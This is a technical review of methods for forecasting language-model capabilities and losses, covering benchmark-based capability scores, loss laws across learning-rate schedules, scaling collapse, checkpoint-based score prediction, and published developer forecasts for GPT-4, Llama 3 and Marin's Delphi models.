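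Since S is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, a forecaster can calculate Y directly from those scores. The published formula for multiplying two-digit numbers is

z = 1.62 MMLU + 1.95 ARC-Challenge + 0.55 HellaSwag − 0.63 WinoGrande + 0.14 TruthfulQA + 6.80 XWinograd + 6.52 HumanEval − 8.00,

with every score written as a fraction. For Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, z is −0.27, which gives a forecast of 43%. Among Llama 2 models, z is also about 2.22 log₁₀C − 4.45, with C in units of 10^21 FLOPs. Any model's ability can therefore be expressed as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

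| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Forecast for multiplication | Compute of an equal Llama 2 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 66B | 7.1 × 10^22 | 10% | 1.1 × 10^22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 43% | 7.6 × 10^22 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 2.3 × 10^22 | 72% | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 88% | 8.2 × 10^23 |

OPT, an older Meta model, used almost as much compute as the smaller Llama 2 model but has a much lower forecast. Phi-2, which Microsoft trained partly on synthetic text, matches a Llama 2 model that used about 12 times as much compute, not counting the compute needed to generate the synthetic text.

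### Emergent tasks, agents and prompting

Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. They usually set the cut-off at the training compute of the smallest Llama 2 model, 8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs. This left 47 models for the fit and 30 for the test, the largest of which was trained with 75 times the cut-off compute.

The researchers chose four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On all four, capability scores predicted the stronger models' results with much less error than training compute did. When they varied the cut-off, by compute or by score, the capability scores had the lower overall error in 7 of 8 comparisons. The forecast for another task, phonetic transcription, did not match the actual rise, possibly because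 none of the eight benchmarks measures a related skill.

They also forecast scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model must take many actions in sequence. They held out the top tenth of models, which were GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The forecasts were close even though the models used for the fit scored more than 10 points lower than those held out. When the researchers held out a fifth of the models instead, the AgentBench forecasts were somewhat too low.

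This evidence is weak because only one or two models were held out per benchmark. The forecasts also used GPT-4's own scores on standard tests, such as 86% on MMLU and 87% on HumanEval, so nobody could have made them before OpenAI had trained GPT-4. Forecasts like these can still save a developer from having to run a slow agent benchmark.

The last test was whether a prompting method that barely helps weak models will help strong ones. The published formulas give these forecasts for GSM8K:

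| Compute of an equal Llama 2 model | Ordinary few-shot prompt | Written reasoning | Vote over five reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| 8.4 × 10^22 | 6.5% | 16.7% | 17.9% |
| 8.4 × 10^23 | 17.0% | 60.7% | 66.0% |

Written reasoning adds half a point in the first row and 44 points in the last. Ruan and colleagues found that formulas fitted to models below the usual cut-off predicted the stronger models' scores well with all three methods. They also reproduced the curves with 12 well-chosen models instead of 47, but 20 models chosen at random gave much worse forecasts.

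### Forecasts for later models

Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models from eight families, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas predicted performance on the emergent tasks well. On GSM8K, the forecasts for the ordinary prompt were slightly off but still better than forecasts based on compute.

This is stronger evidence than the original tests, but the researchers had not stated in advance how large a prediction error would count as a failure. As before, the formulas used each new model's measured benchmark scores, so the check did not test whether capability can be predicted from compute.

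### Were the fitted models already past the emergence point?

Wu and Lo object that such forecasts are usually fitted to data that include models past the emergence threshold, and so do not predict emergence. For the two arithmetic tasks, the usual cut-off left so many nearly perfect models in the fit that Ruan and colleagues reduced it to a quarter of its usual value. The objection can be checked with the published cut-offs and formulas. The last column below gives the score each formula predicts for a Llama 2 model trained with exactly the cut-off compute.

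| Task | Cut-off (FLOPs) | Score at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Persian questions | 8.4 × 10^22 | 2% |
| Unscrambling words | 8.4 × 10^22 | 9% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 2.1 × 10^22 | 16% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.1 × 10^22 | 18% |

The objection clearly applies to arithmetic. Some models below the cut-off were also much more capable than a Llama 2 model with the same compute. For DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a small programming model trained with 1.6 × 10^22 FLOPs, the formula gives a subtraction score of 82%.

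It applies less strongly to the other two tasks, where most of the fitted models were near the bottom of the curve. Ruan and colleagues describe forecasting the rise from models that scored only slightly above random. But those few models largely determine where the curve turns upwards, and the researchers note that the confidence interval can widen when there are very few of them, as with the Persian questions. When they moved to harder tests, such as the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, they chose tests on which some models already did well and raised the cut-off to include more of those models. None of these tests shows that the method works when every available model is still at chance.

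Public models can still help a developer who is behind the leaders, as Qwen2-72B did in Xu and colleagues' forecasts, but they can't help the first developer to approach a new ability. Marin also used outside models in its forecasts for its Delphi series.

### From compute to capability

Forecasting a model that does not exist yet requires predicting its capability scores from smaller models in the same family. Ruan and colleagues' data allow a rough test of this step, using z from the multiplication formula. A straight line through the four smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family, extended about 8 times in compute, gives 98% for the 72-billion-parameter model, compared with 96% when the formula uses that model's real benchmark scores. In BLOOM, an open multilingual family, four smaller models fall on a nearly straight line, but extending it 27 times in compute gives 56% for the 176-billion-parameter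 model, 23 points above the 33% obtained from its real benchmark scores.

Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, tackle this step by sharing information between families. They assume that a few underlying skills determine all the benchmark scores, and that skill k in family i depends on the number of parameters s and training tokens t:

skill = a_ik + b_k log s + c_k log t + d_k log s log t.

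Only the starting level a_ik differs between families, so one small model is enough to place a new family on the curve. A weighted sum of the skills then goes through an S-shaped function whose lower end is the chance score. The last term allows extra parameters to help more when a model has more training data. This could explain part of the difference between the two families above. For every tenfold increase in compute, z rose by 2.7 for Qwen1.5 and by 1.4 for BLOOM, and the Qwen1.5 models had at least seven times as many training tokens.

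Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on data from 30 model families and 12 benchmarks. They left out one family at a time, gave Sloth only that family's smallest model, and predicted the scores of the larger ones. Sloth's average errors were often lower than those of compute-based laws. Its errors were also similar to or lower than those of a version that modelled each benchmark separately, which supports the idea that benchmarks depend on shared skills.

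When the researchers used three skills, they named them reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on model size, while knowledge depended on both size and data. They also predicted HumanEval scores for Llama 3 70B without using any of that model's results. To do this, they forecast the model's skills and then converted them into a score. A developer could have made this forecast before training the model, unlike the GPT-4 agent forecast.

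Sloth can in principle forecast emergence in a family whose smallest model is at chance on the target test, because it can estimate the family's skills from scores on other tests. It still needs data from other families to learn how those skills relate to scores on the target test. Polo and colleagues warn that the most accurate version of Sloth, which uses a neural network to learn the shape of the final curve, may not extrapolate to models very different from those in the data.

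### Filling gaps in a table of scores

*Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) predicts a model's missing scores from a table of 72 models and 29 tasks, in which 56% of the scores were known. It uses the technique by which online shops predict what a customer will like from the ratings of customers with similar tastes. The simplest version gives each model and each task a short list of numbers, and predicts a score by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If a model has the numbers (0.8, 0.3) and a task has (0.5, 0.4), the predicted score is 0.40 + 0.12, or 52%. An algorithm adjusts the numbers to fit the known scores.

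Zhang and colleagues hid 5% of the known scores in their table and predicted them with a mean error of 9.5 percentage points. A neural network that also used facts such as model size and the type of task reduced the error to 7.9 points. The test is partly easy because the table includes several versions of some benchmarks. WinoGrande, for example, appears with zero, one and five solved examples, so a hidden score may have a near-duplicate in the same row. But published scores for the same model and task often differ by up to 10 points, which limits how accurate any such method can be.

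Larger models were harder to predict. For 11 of them, the method's mean error was 16.5 points when it had none of the model's scores and 13.1 when it had two. These averages exclude a twelfth, Llama 2 70B, because its entry in the published table appears to contain a misprint. For Gemma 7B, having two scores raised the error from 17.6 to 25.9 points. Without any prior scores, an ordinary scaling law had a lower mean squared error than the method, although Zhang and colleagues point out that its forecasts clustered around 50% regardless of the task.

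Collaborative Performance Prediction did worst on some entirely new tasks. On HumanEval, its root-mean-square error was about 35 points with no results for the task and 28 with results from two models. On BIG-bench Hard, results from two models reduced the error from 27 points to 9. The method can therefore fill in missing scores on familiar tests, but it can learn almost nothing from a task that every model has failed.

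### Unknown data, leaked questions and practice for the test

All these methods assume that a benchmark score means the same thing for every model. Developers rarely publish their full training data, so a forecaster often can't check this. An odd weight in a forecasting formula can be a sign that the assumption is wrong. In Ruan and colleagues' formula for three-digit subtraction, the largest weight by far, 34.27, is on XWinograd, a multilingual test of what pronouns refer to. A one-point rise on that test would raise a subtraction forecast from 50% to 58%. Pronouns have little to do with subtraction, so the weight probably reflects differences between the model families in the sample.

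Leaked test questions can also distort a forecast. If a model has memorized answers to MMLU, its capability score will be too high, and so will forecasts for tasks whose formulas give MMLU a positive weight. *BAITBENCH* (2026) explains that leaks are hard to rule out because searching the training data for exact matches misses paraphrased questions, and because a model can also learn from datasets derived from the benchmark. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for leaks.

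Practice on a test's format may matter more. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task, and do not consider it cheating. Some developers add question-and-answer text during pretraining, and others choose their data by its effect on benchmark scores. Among the study's 56 models, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones with the same compute by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. If a model's GSM8K score rose by 19 points but the model became no better as an agent, Ruan and colleagues' formula for predicting AgentBoard scores would still raise its forecast from 40% to about 50%.

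Fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it can correct for differences in earlier training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap between old and new models fell to half a point on both tests. To check whether such training could explain the original gap, they fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies and originals differed by 9 and 22 points on the two tests, and giving both groups the same further training removed these gaps.

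Leaked test data is a less likely explanation for the MMLU gap. When the researchers compared the probabilities that models assigned to the text of each answer, instead of asking for a letter, the newer models' advantage nearly disappeared, as it did on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Memorized answers would probably have helped in both formats. This doesn't rule out leaks in particular models.

The correction also changes where abilities seem to emerge. Before it, every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU, while Qwen1.5 models did much better with similar compute. After fine-tuning, the two families and Llama 2 followed similar curves, and the older models' emergence point moved to about 17 times less compute. An emergence point estimated from a mixture of families therefore depends partly on how much each developer's training data resembled the test.

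Giving every model the same fine-tuning makes models from different developers easier to compare, but it requires access to their weights, which rules out models such as GPT-4. It also means that the corrected curve predicts scores after fine-tuning. A forecaster who wants the ordinary few-shot score has to infer it from the fine-tuned results, as Snell and colleagues do with their emergence law.

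## What can a training run's early checkpoints say about its end?

Once a large run has begun, its developer can measure checkpoints of the model whose abilities they want to predict. The checkpoints have the finished model's size, architecture and tokenizer, and usually its training data, which avoids most of the problems of comparing different developers' models. Researchers can now predict a run's loss curve to within about 1%. Their best forecasts of test scores are off by about 2 percentage points on average, but nobody has shown that these forecasts work while a score is still at chance level. Researchers have also used an internal measurement to detect signs of an ability before it appeared, but only in very small models.

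### Why a loss curve bends near the end

The learning rate sets how far the algorithm adjusts the parameters at each training step, after processing one batch of text. Developers set a learning-rate schedule in advance, which determines how the rate changes during the run. Most schedules start with a warmup, in which the rate rises from zero to its peak. In the popular cosine schedule, the rate then declines along a cosine curve, usually to a tenth of the peak. In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, it stays at the peak for most of the run and falls only in the last 10 to 20% of the steps.

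Loss drops faster when the rate falls. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, compare training to going down a slide while swinging from wall to wall. A high rate gives quick progress down the slide but wide swings. Lowering the rate shrinks the swings, which reduces the loss, but it also slows the descent. Their law has a term for each effect:

L = L0 + A × S1^(−α) − C × S2.

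S1 is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, a rough measure of how far the model's parameters have moved. S2 measures how far the learning rate has fallen. Recent cuts count for less, because the loss responds to them with a delay. With the paper's setting, a cut has had 63% of its effect after 1,000 steps.

For a model with 594 million parameters and a peak rate of 0.0002, the fitted law was

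L = 2.628 + 0.429 × S1^(−0.550) − 0.411 × S2.

Suppose a developer trains this model for 60,000 steps, holding the rate at its peak until step 48,000 and then lowering it steadily to zero. Ignoring the warmup, the formula gives these losses:

| Step | Loss if the rate stays at its peak | Loss with the planned schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 2.809 | 2.809 |
| 48,000 | 2.752 | 2.752 |
| 54,000 | 2.744 | 2.711 |
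| 60,000 | 2.737 | 2.669 |

Simply extending the curve from step 48,000 would give a forecast final loss of 2.737 nats, which is 0.068 too high. An error of that size could make a forecast of emergence badly wrong. If an ability appeared at a loss of 2.70, the extended curve would not reach that loss until about step 128,000, long after the end of the run, whereas the model would reach it at about step 55,500 with the planned schedule.

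For the same reason, a checkpoint from halfway through a run is not equivalent to a finished model trained on half as much data. The Chinchilla formula describes final losses, after the learning rate has come down. It predicts too low a loss for a checkpoint whose learning rate is still high.

### The Multi-Power Law

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, describe the effect of each cut in more detail. Their law gives the loss at step t after the warmup as

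L(t) = L0 + A × (S1(t) + S_W)^(−α) − LD(t),

where LD(t), the loss reduction from lowering the rate, is the sum over all steps k up to t of

B × (η_(k−1) − η_k) × [1 − (C × η_k^(−γ) × S_k(t) + 1)^(−β)].

The terms have the following meanings:

- L0 is the loss that an endless run at a constant rate would approach.
- S_W is the sum of the learning rates during the warmup, and S1(t) is the sum since then. A and α control how the loss falls with this distance.
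- η_k is the learning rate at step k, so η_(k−1) − η_k is the size of the cut made at that step. B converts the size of a cut into the drop in loss that it eventually produces.
- The square bracket is the share of that drop that has arrived by step t. It rises from near 0 towards 1 as S_k(t), the sum of the learning rates since the cut, grows. C, β and γ control its speed.

Luo and colleagues worked out the last term by comparing runs that had covered the same distance. In one experiment, they cut the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00009 after 8,000 steps. Another 3,000 steps at the lower rate cover the same distance as 900 at the higher one, so they compared the loss at step 11,000 with that of a run that stayed at the higher rate, at step 8,900. As training continued, the gap in loss at equal distances grew to about 0.09 nats and levelled off. The exponential curve implied by Tissue and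 colleagues' law would have flattened while the measured gap was still slowly rising.

To test the law, the researchers trained models with 25, 100 and 400 million parameters. For each size, they fitted the law's seven constants to three runs: 24,000 steps at a constant learning rate, 24,000 with a cosine schedule, and 16,000 with one sudden cut in the rate. They then predicted the loss curves of six other runs, including two that lasted 72,000 steps and two with warmup-stable-decay schedules, which none of the fitted runs had used.

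| Parameters | Mean error, Multi-Power Law (nats) | Mean error, earlier law (nats) | Worst error, Multi-Power Law | Worst error, earlier law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0039 | 0.0047 | 0.40% | 0.47% |
| 100 million | 0.0038 | 0.0068 | 0.58% | 0.94% |
| 400 million | 0.0053 | 0.0071 | 0.70% | 1.00% |

Runs that differed only in random seed varied in loss by about 0.001 nats, so neither law has much room to improve. The Multi-Power Law was more accurate at every size, though two of the six test runs had sudden cuts in the learning rate, which suit that law. Tissue and colleagues had already reported a mean error of about 0.2% for their law. They fitted it to two 20,000-step runs and used it to predict the loss of 60,000-step runs under schedules not used in the fit, including one in which the learning rate repeatedly rose again.

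Luo and colleagues also used their law to search for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. Models trained with the schedules it found reached a final loss more than 0.02 nats lower than models trained with a cosine schedule. This is stronger evidence for the law than a close fit, because a law that could only reproduce familiar curves would probably have selected worse schedules.

The Multi-Power Law needs at most three training runs to fit, but it has no term for model size, so those runs must use a model the same size as the target. In the main test, the three runs totaled 64,000 steps, nearly as many as a single 72,000-step target run. In another test, the law was fitted to only two 24,000-step runs and predicted the final loss of a 128,000-step run. Its error was less than a third of that of a Chinchilla-style fit, and it used about a fifth as much compute. Even so, the method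 is better suited to comparing many schedules than to forecasting a single run that needs a lot of compute.

The forecaster still needs those extra runs to learn the effect of the cuts, because the early part of the expensive run can't show it. While the learning rate is constant, every cut in the formula is zero, so LD(t) is zero whatever the values of B, C, β and γ. Training smaller models would be the cheapest way to get the extra runs.

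### Scaling collapse

Loss curves from small and large models can have the same shape. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, rescaled each curve with

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L0)/(L(1) − L0),

where x is the fraction of training completed and L0 is the floor of the scaling law. Every rescaled curve ends at 1. The researchers trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict chess moves or the contents of small images, and gave each model the amount of data that made best use of its compute. The rescaled curves for different sizes almost coincided, which they call scaling collapse. When the learning rate fell to zero, the curves for different sizes differed by less, over much of the run, than the original loss curves of identical models with different random seeds.

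The corrected Chinchilla formula, treated as the loss curve of a run at a constant learning rate, shows roughly why this happens. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss 0.816 nats above the floor halfway through training and 0.713 above it at the end. For a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the values are 0.157 and 0.138. In both cases, the halfway value is about 1.14 times the final one. The ratios match because the parameter and data terms stay in nearly the same proportion to each other as the models grow. Qiu and colleagues argue that changing the learning-rate schedule then changes the curves of all sizes by about the same factor, provided that the schedule depends only on the fraction of training completed.

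The curves separate if larger models are trained on too much data or with the wrong learning rate. In one test, this separation revealed a badly scaled learning rate even among small models whose final losses were almost identical.

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, tested the idea on language models at the chip company Cerebras. They found that three things must match across sizes: the learning-rate schedule, the number of training tokens per parameter, and the optimizer's timescale, which is the fraction of the run over which it in effect averages its updates. The timescale is

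τ = B/(ηλD),

where B is the batch size in tokens, η is the learning rate, D is the total number of training tokens, and λ is the weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters. Meta's Llama 2 models differ in tokens per parameter and in timescale, and their curves do not coincide. Bergsma and colleagues matched all three in their own Celerity series, which has 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, and most of the curves did.

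### Finding faults and stopping runs early

Developers can check a run against a shared curve. The final loss is unknown during training, so Bergsma and colleagues chose the value that best aligned the stretch between 25% and 50% of the run with the smallest model's curve. They divided by the final loss without subtracting a floor because this aligned their curves best.

A fault in their first run of the 1.8-billion-parameter model did not visibly raise even the smoothed loss until training was more than 90% complete. Comparison with the 500-million-parameter model showed that the run had left the shared curve at about 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of hardware. The researchers traced the fault to a numerical error in the code that calculates the loss, which occurred only when the hardware processed batches in pieces of certain sizes. After they fixed the error and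 restarted from an earlier checkpoint, the new run followed the curve. Stopping a faulty run at 60% instead of 90% saves 30% of its planned compute.

A run can depart from the curve without being faulty. Among the Celerity models with the most data per parameter, the larger ones' training loss fell below the shared curve late in the run, while their loss on unseen text continued as expected.

The second use is to choose settings for a large model without finishing every trial run. For each candidate setting, the developer trains a small model with the same schedule, tokens per parameter and timescale, and divides its loss curve by its final loss. The developer then trains the large model part of the way and finds the divisor that best aligns its partial loss curve with the same part of the small model's scaled curve. This divisor is the large model's predicted final loss. For example, if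 the small model's loss after 30% of training is 1.10 times its final loss, and the large model's loss at that point is 2.53, the prediction is 2.53 / 1.10 = 2.30.

To avoid training a small model for every setting, Bergsma and colleagues fitted a formula for the curve's shape to 112 runs of a 111-million-parameter model. The formula predicted the rescaled curves of 3.3-billion-parameter models with a mean error of 0.54%. They used it to choose the weight decay for two large models. It let them choose a setting almost as good as the true best after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and after 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter one. Choosing the run currently ahead worked early on for the larger model but failed for the smaller.

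If a developer has five settings to compare, stopping all five runs at 30% and finishing only the best takes the compute of 2.2 full runs instead of 5. Stopping at 10% takes 1.4. But the safe stopping point varies. When the researchers compared batch sizes for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, their method beat picking the setting currently in the lead only after 40% of training. The loss at the largest batch size was so noisy that its forecast was very inaccurate.

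All these results come from runs that used the same mixture of text throughout and went through it once. Bergsma and colleagues point out that most developers now add selected mathematics, code, instructions or benchmark training questions near the end of training, which could break the collapse. It could also raise test scores with no sign of this in earlier checkpoints.

### From losses to test scores

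Even a perfect forecast of loss still has to become a forecast of a score. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replace the usual S-shaped conversion curve with a small neural network, NeuNeu, that learned from other models' training runs. It has 19.5 million parameters and receives three kinds of input:

- the model's accuracy on a test at each checkpoint so far
- the amount of compute between those checkpoints, and between the latest one and the point to forecast
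- the probability that the latest checkpoint gives to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text.

The individual token probabilities contain information that the average loss does not. A model with a loss of 1 nat on each of two tokens gives both a probability of 37%. A model with losses of 0.1 and 1.9 nats has the same average loss but gives them probabilities of 90% and 15%. NeuNeu outputs a range of possible accuracies, and its forecast is the middle value.

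The researchers trained NeuNeu on 144 public runs, covering 24 datasets and six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters. They tested it on runs with new random seeds, a new dataset and new model families, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. In each test, it received accuracies from the first 20% of a run and predicted the rest, so the longest forecasts extended to five times the compute already used. Its mean error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that convert average loss into accuracy. About 78% of the true scores fell inside its 80% prediction intervals. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves.

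The logistic curves had an advantage in this comparison because they received the true later losses, which a real forecaster would have to predict. But each task had only one curve, which was fitted to other runs and did not use the new run's early scores. A version of NeuNeu with no loss information achieved about 90% of the improvement, so most of the gain comes from a flexible network that can use those scores.

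| Test | Mean error if one always predicts the training runs' average | Logistic curve | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

The 66 tasks appear to be nine separate tests plus MMLU's 57 subjects, because with that breakdown the published errors for single tests, in percentage points, reproduce the overall averages. If so, MMLU largely determines those averages. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, was the hardest to predict. Its scores are erratic in small models. In Bergsma and colleagues' Celerity series, they were 53%, 61%, 48%, 65% and 67% from the smallest model to the largest, with chance at 50%.

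### Tests still at chance level

Hu, Pan and colleagues report errors by test, not by whether the early checkpoints beat chance, so their results don't directly show whether NeuNeu can forecast emergence. Its design makes this doubtful because the network receives no description of the task. This lets it make forecasts for tests absent from its training data, but it also means that two tests with the same past scores get the same forecast from the same checkpoint. If both have stayed at 25%, and one will soon rise while the other never will, NeuNeu can't distinguish them and could at best give both a wide interval.

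The token probabilities might still indicate that a model is nearing a stage where abilities often appear, but on MMLU they reduced the mean error only from 2.1 points to 2.0.

A low average error can also hide a missed emergence. Suppose a score stays at 25% until 90% of the way through training, then climbs steadily to 45%. A forecast of 25% throughout, made from the first 20% of the run, would miss the rise, yet its mean error over the rest of the run would be 1.25 points, lower than NeuNeu's average. A fair test would report errors separately for runs that begin at chance and later rise, and count false alarms among runs that never rise. Hu, Pan and colleagues also studied only classification tasks, so their results don't cover tasks with open-ended answers, where scores often stay near zero.

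*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) addresses the easier problem of estimating how well checkpoints do on a test during training. It trained small predictors, called probes, on one checkpoint and applied them to later ones. On AIME, a probe trained on checkpoint 200 predicted performance at checkpoint 1,200 about as well as a probe trained on checkpoint 1,200 itself. Such probes may reduce the compute needed for frequent testing, but they can't estimate a checkpoint's ability before that checkpoint exists.

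### A warning from inside the network

Howe's forecasts of in-context copying, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, came before the ability appeared. They relied on a precursor, an attention head that looks back at the previous token, and gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training run. Intervals 300 steps wide contained the true emergence time in all 15 held-out runs. The same rule, fixed in advance, succeeded in 10 of 10 runs with a changed model and data and 9 of 10 in a new artificial language. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between precursor and ability, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportional one, which succeeded in 5 of 5 further runs. Howe also made 33 models unable to copy. For ten of them, attending to the previous token was useful in the training language for another reason, and the precursor alone gave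 a false alarm in all ten. Requiring early signs of copying as well removed these false alarms. These results come from tiny two-layer models trained on artificial languages with a single consumer graphics card. The precursor also came first in public checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo models with up to about 1 billion parameters, but those checkpoints were too few and too widely spaced to test forecasts for single runs. The method also requires knowing which component comes before an ability, and nobody knows this for most abilities that concern safety teams.

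## What have developers predicted before or during large runs, and how accurate were they?

Developers have forecast the final loss of large runs to within 1%, in one case using models trained with 300 times less compute. Forecasts of test scores are rarer, and developers have mostly described their accuracy in words instead of figures. In each score forecast below, either the small models could already do the task occasionally or part of the forecast came from stronger existing models, so none relied only on models from before the ability emerged.

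| Model | What the developer forecast | Extrapolation factor | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Loss on OpenAI's own code | At least 10,000 | "High accuracy", no figure |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Pass rates on most HumanEval problems | At least 1,000 | Mostly accurate, no figure |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | Accuracy on ARC-Challenge | About 3,800 | Slightly too low, no figure |
| Delphi 25B (2026) | Final loss | About 300 | Within 0.2% |
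| Marin 129B (2026) | Final loss | – | Within 1% |
| Marin 535B (2026) | Loss on a fixed collection of text | About 300 | Off by 0.058 nats on average early in the run |

### GPT-4's loss

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It fitted the scaling law L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. OpenAI chose to forecast loss because it is less noisy than other measures across different amounts of compute.

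OpenAI says the scaling law predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy, but doesn't give the error. It also withheld the model's size, training compute and data. The published graph shows the other models' compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders can't convert the forecast into FLOPs.

### GPT-4's coding ability

For HumanEval, OpenAI used a law for the average logarithm of the pass rate:

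−E_P[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k).

E_P is the average over a set of problems P, and α and k are positive constants. The left side shrinks towards zero as pass rates approach 100%. In a made-up example, the left side is 4 for a model trained with 1/100,000 of the target's compute and 2 for a model trained with 1/1,000. Then k is about 0.15, and the law predicts 0.71 for the target. The values 4, 2 and 0.71 correspond to typical pass rates of 2%, 14% and 49%.

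"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which can be very different from an ordinary test score. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, its ordinary score is the average, 45%, but the geometric mean is 3%. If the second pass rate rises to 1%, the geometric mean rises to 9.5%, while the average barely changes. OpenAI's measure can therefore track progress on hard problems that an ordinary score would miss. But even a perfect forecast of it would not determine the ordinary score. GPT-4 scored 67% on all of HumanEval, and OpenAI published no forecast of that score.

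The law can't include a problem that a model never solves, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore used only problems and models for which every model solved every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the other 149 into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. It then registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information from before training began.

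OpenAI shows the result for the third-easiest bucket, where the prediction was very accurate. It says the predictions for the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest bucket. It doesn't say how large that miss was or what caused it. The way the problems were sorted may have contributed. If some problems were put in the easiest bucket because the small models happened to do unusually well on them, a trend fitted to those models would overestimate how well a larger model would do.

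This was a forecast of further improvement in an ability that repeated sampling had already detected in the small models. A forecast from models that did not yet have the ability would have needed to include problems they never solved, but the selection rule excluded those. The 15 omitted problems make up 9% of the benchmark.

OpenAI published these forecasts together with the results, so readers also can't tell whether it made others that failed.

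### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI gives Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. The model must decide whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. In the prompt's solved examples, good bets win and bad bets lose. In the question that follows, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins, so a model that judges the bet by its outcome answers incorrectly.

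Earlier models had done worse on this task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted a further decline instead of an improvement. This shows a risk of extrapolation, but it is not a recorded forecasting failure, because OpenAI reports no forecast for this task.

OpenAI left BIG-bench out of GPT-4's reported results because parts of the benchmark had accidentally entered its training data. Those results could have been a useful test of many other published cases of emergence.

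OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before future large runs began, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. This would be stricter than what it did for GPT-4, when it registered coding forecasts at some point before the run ended.

### Llama 3

Meta's technical report on Llama 3 (2024) describes a forecast of ARC-Challenge accuracy for its largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta based the forecast on small models trained with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOPs, while the largest model used 3.8 × 10^25. It first used compute to predict the model's loss on the correct answers, then converted that loss into accuracy with a sigmoid. Meta reports that the forecast slightly underestimated the final score. It presents this as a method for forecasting before pretraining begins, but doesn't say when it made this forecast.

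On the same test, Bhagia and colleagues' model ladder missed by 10 to 11 points at much smaller extrapolation factors. One important difference is that Meta also fitted its sigmoid to scores from the older Llama 2 models, some of which were trained with far more compute than the small models, so it had data on how accuracy rises at losses the small models had not reached.

The result was also easier to guess than most. GPT-4 had scored 96% on ARC-Challenge a year earlier, so anyone who expected Meta's model to be about as strong could have made a good forecast without training any small models. Errors in the predicted loss also change the forecast less near the top of the sigmoid than on its steep part.

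### Delphi's loss

Marin's forecasts are easier to check because the project publishes its models, data recipes and training logs. Marin trained its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters, on 628 billion tokens, using about 10^23 FLOPs. The project's preregistered forecast of that model's loss was within 0.2% of the actual value.

Marin put much of its work into making the small runs comparable with the large one. At each compute budget up to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, it trained models of different sizes to find the best use of that budget. It then used a fixed recipe to set the training choices for larger budgets. For example, the recipe multiplies the learning rate by (2.5 billion/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens. This factor is 0.73 for 7 billion tokens and 0.19 for the largest model. Without such rules, a large model might be tuned worse than the small ones, and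 its loss would then be higher than the forecast.

*Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) compared several methods on seven larger Delphi runs: three at 10^21 FLOPs, three at 10^22 and one at 10^23. Marin's forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average, while a Chinchilla formula fitted to the 81 smaller runs missed by 0.149 nats, about eight times as much. A 0.2% error on a loss of 2.5 nats would be only 0.005 nats, which suggests that the forecast for the largest model was more accurate than Marin's average.

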